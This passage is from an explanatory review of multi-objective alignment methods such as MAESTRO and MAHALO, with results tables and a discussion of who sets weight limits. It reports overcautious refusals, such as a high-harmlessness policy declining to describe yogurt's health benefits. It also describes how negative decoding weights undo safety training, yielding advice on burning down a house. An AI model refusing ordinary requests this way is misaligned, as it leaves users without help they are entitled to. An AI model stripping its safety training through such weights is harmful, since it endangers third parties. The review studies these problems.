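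The adversary favours weights on which the policy scores low, even if the policy has more room to improve on others. Suppose the best possible score is 1 for one set of weights and 5 for another, and the policy scores 1 and 3. The adversary favours the first set, where the policy can't improve. Lee and colleagues call the update a heuristic because it uses ranks and so doesn't exactly minimise the formula above.

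The MAESTRO experiments trained Llama-2-7B on the Anthropic conversations, on Reddit posts to summarise, and on BeaverTails, a dataset that includes many harmful requests. They compared MAESTRO with MORLHF, Rewarded Soups and RiC, and also with Bone Soups, which averages policies trained on mixed rewards, and Panacea, which feeds the weights into added parameters instead of the prompt. The table gives the average hypervolume over five runs, and the training time for harmlessness and helpfulness on BeaverTails.

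| Method | Harmless and helpful | Humorous and helpful | Good and faithful summary | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MORLHF, 11 sets of weights | not reported | not reported | not reported | 101.94 |
| Rewarded Soups | 8.79 | 5.54 | 0.92 | 18.53 |
| Bone Soups | 9.48 | 6.98 | 1.47 | at least 18.78 |
| RiC | 6.60 | 4.55 | 1.32 | 20.12 |
| Panacea | 7.72 | 4.46 | 0.79 | 20.37 |
| MAESTRO | 10.59 | 8.87 | 1.48 | 8.95 |

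MAESTRO took about a tenth as long to train as MORLHF, which trains a separate policy for each of eleven sets of weights. In the graphs, MAESTRO's fronts match or exceed MORLHF's. On the two BeaverTails pairs, its lead over the less compute-intensive methods is much larger than the variation between runs. It also had the best worst-case result for users. On harmlessness and helpfulness, its lowest weighted score for any set of weights was 0.76, compared with 0.41 for the next best method.

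MAESTRO had no real lead over Bone Soups on summaries. The two reward models used for that task ranked responses almost independently, so there was little conflict to manage. With a different reward model for summary quality, MAESTRO's whole front shrank to a single point.

The policy seems to have learned something general about following percentages. After training on harmlessness and helpfulness, it could also trade humour against helpfulness when only the prompt changed, over a range four to five times as wide as the same prompts produced before this training.

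### MAHALO: one output layer for each goal

All the objectives so far came from learned scores. *Simultaneous Multi-objective Alignment Across Verifiable and Non-verifiable Rewards* (Shen, Xia and colleagues, ICML 2026) combines such objectives with correctness that a program can check. Its system, MAHALO, gives a language model one output layer per objective on top of a shared network. Each layer learns from its own preference pairs through DPO. For mathematics, one layer learns from pairs of a correct and an incorrect solution, and another from pairs of an engaging and a dull one.

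During generation, the system takes a weighted average of the layers' outputs before converting them to probabilities. Multi-objective decoding uses the same rule, but here the large network runs only once per token. Generation took 13% longer with two layers than with one.

MAHALO can also steer a response while writing it. At each step, the model proposes five continuations, a scorer rates them, and the best one stays. The scorer has to judge unfinished responses, so the team trained it on estimates of how each step will turn out. For mathematics, they completed a solution several times from step t and averaged

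$$r_t+\gamma^{\,n-t}z,$$

where r_t is an existing model's rating of the step, z is 1 if the final answer was correct and 0 otherwise, n is the number of steps, and γ is 0.9. With five steps still to go, a correct ending adds 0.59. For engagement, they completed the solution eight times and labelled the step engaging if a judge model liked more than half of the results.

The results on mathematics, with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, were as follows.

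| Method | Correct | Engaging |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 71.1% | 50.1% |
| DPO on all pairs, one output layer | 72.5% | 71.6% |
| Averaged parameters of two DPO models | 72.6% | 73.5% |
| MAHALO, correctness layer only | 73.5% | 86.7% |
| MAHALO, engagement layer only | 72.7% | 88.4% |
| MAHALO, equal weights | 72.5% | 87.3% |
| The same, with a correctness scorer choosing steps | 80.0% | 85.5% |

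Training improved engagement far more than correctness, while choosing among steps was the most effective way to improve correctness. Shen and colleagues therefore suggest putting effort into search where answers can be checked and into training where quality is subjective.

But a user who adjusted the weights here would barely notice a difference. Moving all the weight from correctness to engagement changes the two scores by 0.8 and 1.7 percentage points, not much more than the variation between runs. MAHALO still produced a better model on both objectives. Choosing a different scorer has a larger effect than changing the weights. With an engagement scorer and a prompt asking for an engaging style, 90.6% of solutions were engaging, compared with 68.1% without the prompt.

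The team used reward models to score answers to general questions for helpfulness, honesty and truthfulness. Training with PPO on an equally weighted sum of the scores raised helpfulness from 0.580 to 0.676 but lowered honesty from 0.304 to 0.292 and truthfulness from 0.189 to 0.146. MAHALO with equal weights raised helpfulness to 0.639, honesty to 0.369 and truthfulness to 0.248. These goals usually favor the same response, but in 24% of cases the more helpful response was not the more honest one.

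The third task was tutoring students in Python. MAHALO raised accuracy from 65.6% to 68.9% and engagement from 32.2% to 45.1%. Ordinary DPO reached 70.4% and 44.6%, so separate layers made little difference. It is unclear whether adding a scorer helped, because the paper reports accuracy for the same combination as both 71.6% and 66.6%.

### Do the weights mean what users think they mean?

Someone who asks MAESTRO for "50% harmless, 50% helpful" sets the coefficients on two reward models' raw scores. If harmlessness scores typically differ by four points between two responses and helpfulness scores by one, harmlessness will decide nearly every comparison. Normalising each reward separately, as GDPO does, would even out the scales, but the number of helpfulness points needed to offset one harmlessness point would then vary from prompt to prompt.

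The names of the objectives can also mislead. MAESTRO's humour score comes from a classifier that gives higher scores to brief, casual replies, so the prompt describes humour as keeping the answer short and perhaps asking a quick question. A user who turns up the humour hoping for a joke may not get one. When the team asked which animals one can hunt for fun, the fully "helpful" policy listed some, the balanced one added a reminder to check local laws, and the fully "harmless" one refused to answer. The balanced answer is arguably the least likely to lead to harm, since a refusal leaves the user without the reminder.

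Sometimes the reward model's score is wrong. On the Anthropic conversations, policies with a high weight on harmlessness refused to describe the health benefits of yogurt. The reward model used in training scored such refusals highly, but a different harmlessness model penalised them. Under the new scorers, raising the harmlessness weight beyond the middle of the range made responses worse on *both* objectives with every method. The apparent trade-off in training was therefore partly due to an error in one reward model. MAESTRO kept its lead over the other methods under the new scorers, whereas RiC fell far behind.

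Better steering can't correct errors in the reward models, because it only gives the user more precise control over a flawed score. If a helpfulness model favours long answers, asking for more helpfulness will produce longer answers. Hypervolume and Kendall's tau are calculated from the same kind of scores, so a good result on them doesn't rule out these errors.

He and colleagues accept that human evaluation would be stronger evidence than the reward models they used. Shen and colleagues did include a small human check, in which three people read solutions to 100 mathematics problems. By majority vote, 64% of the starting model's solutions were engaging, compared with 87% of MAHALO's. The readers individually called between 39% and 80% of the starting model's solutions engaging, so they understood the word quite differently. The check tested only whether MAHALO was more engaging overall,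 not whether changing the weights had the effect that people expected.

### Who sets the limits?

Before users can choose any weights, someone has to decide which objectives to include, which model scores each one, and what range each weight can take. A user who cares about privacy can't give it more weight if the only controls are for helpfulness, harmlessness and humour.

The range of weights users can choose matters most for safety. A user who asks for shorter answers bears most of the consequences, but one who sets the harmlessness weight to zero may be planning to hurt someone else. MAESTRO's training and tests include a harmlessness weight of zero, so a company that offered the full range would let users choose a setting that gives the model no incentive to refuse.

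Multi-objective decoding even works with negative weights, as long as the weights add up to 1. Shi and colleagues gave a weight of 5 to a policy not trained for safety and a weight of −4 to one that was. The average harmlessness score fell from −8.3 to −14.9, and the combined model, now more dangerous than either policy alone, offered enthusiastic advice to someone who wanted to burn down their parents' house. A company can forbid negative weights if it runs the models itself, but not after it has published the separate policies.

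A minimum weight on harmlessness is not enough either. Suppose the minimum is 0.3, and a dangerous answer scores 10 for helpfulness and 0 for harmlessness, while a refusal scores 0 and 10. At that minimum, the dangerous answer still has the higher weighted score, 7 to 3. Limiting what the model may do requires a rule that applies to each response, like the veto in the dementia-care experiment. Users could then adjust length, tone or detail within that limit. A maximum weight may also be sensible, given what happened with the yogurt.

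Rame and colleagues favour "personalization within bounds", a phrase from earlier work. Personalized models could serve groups that a model built for the average user neglects, but they could also reinforce people's biases and narrow the information they see. Rame and colleagues suggest setting the bounds with policies trained on diverse and carefully inspected rewards. The people who choose and inspect those rewards would then decide which trade-offs everyone else can make.
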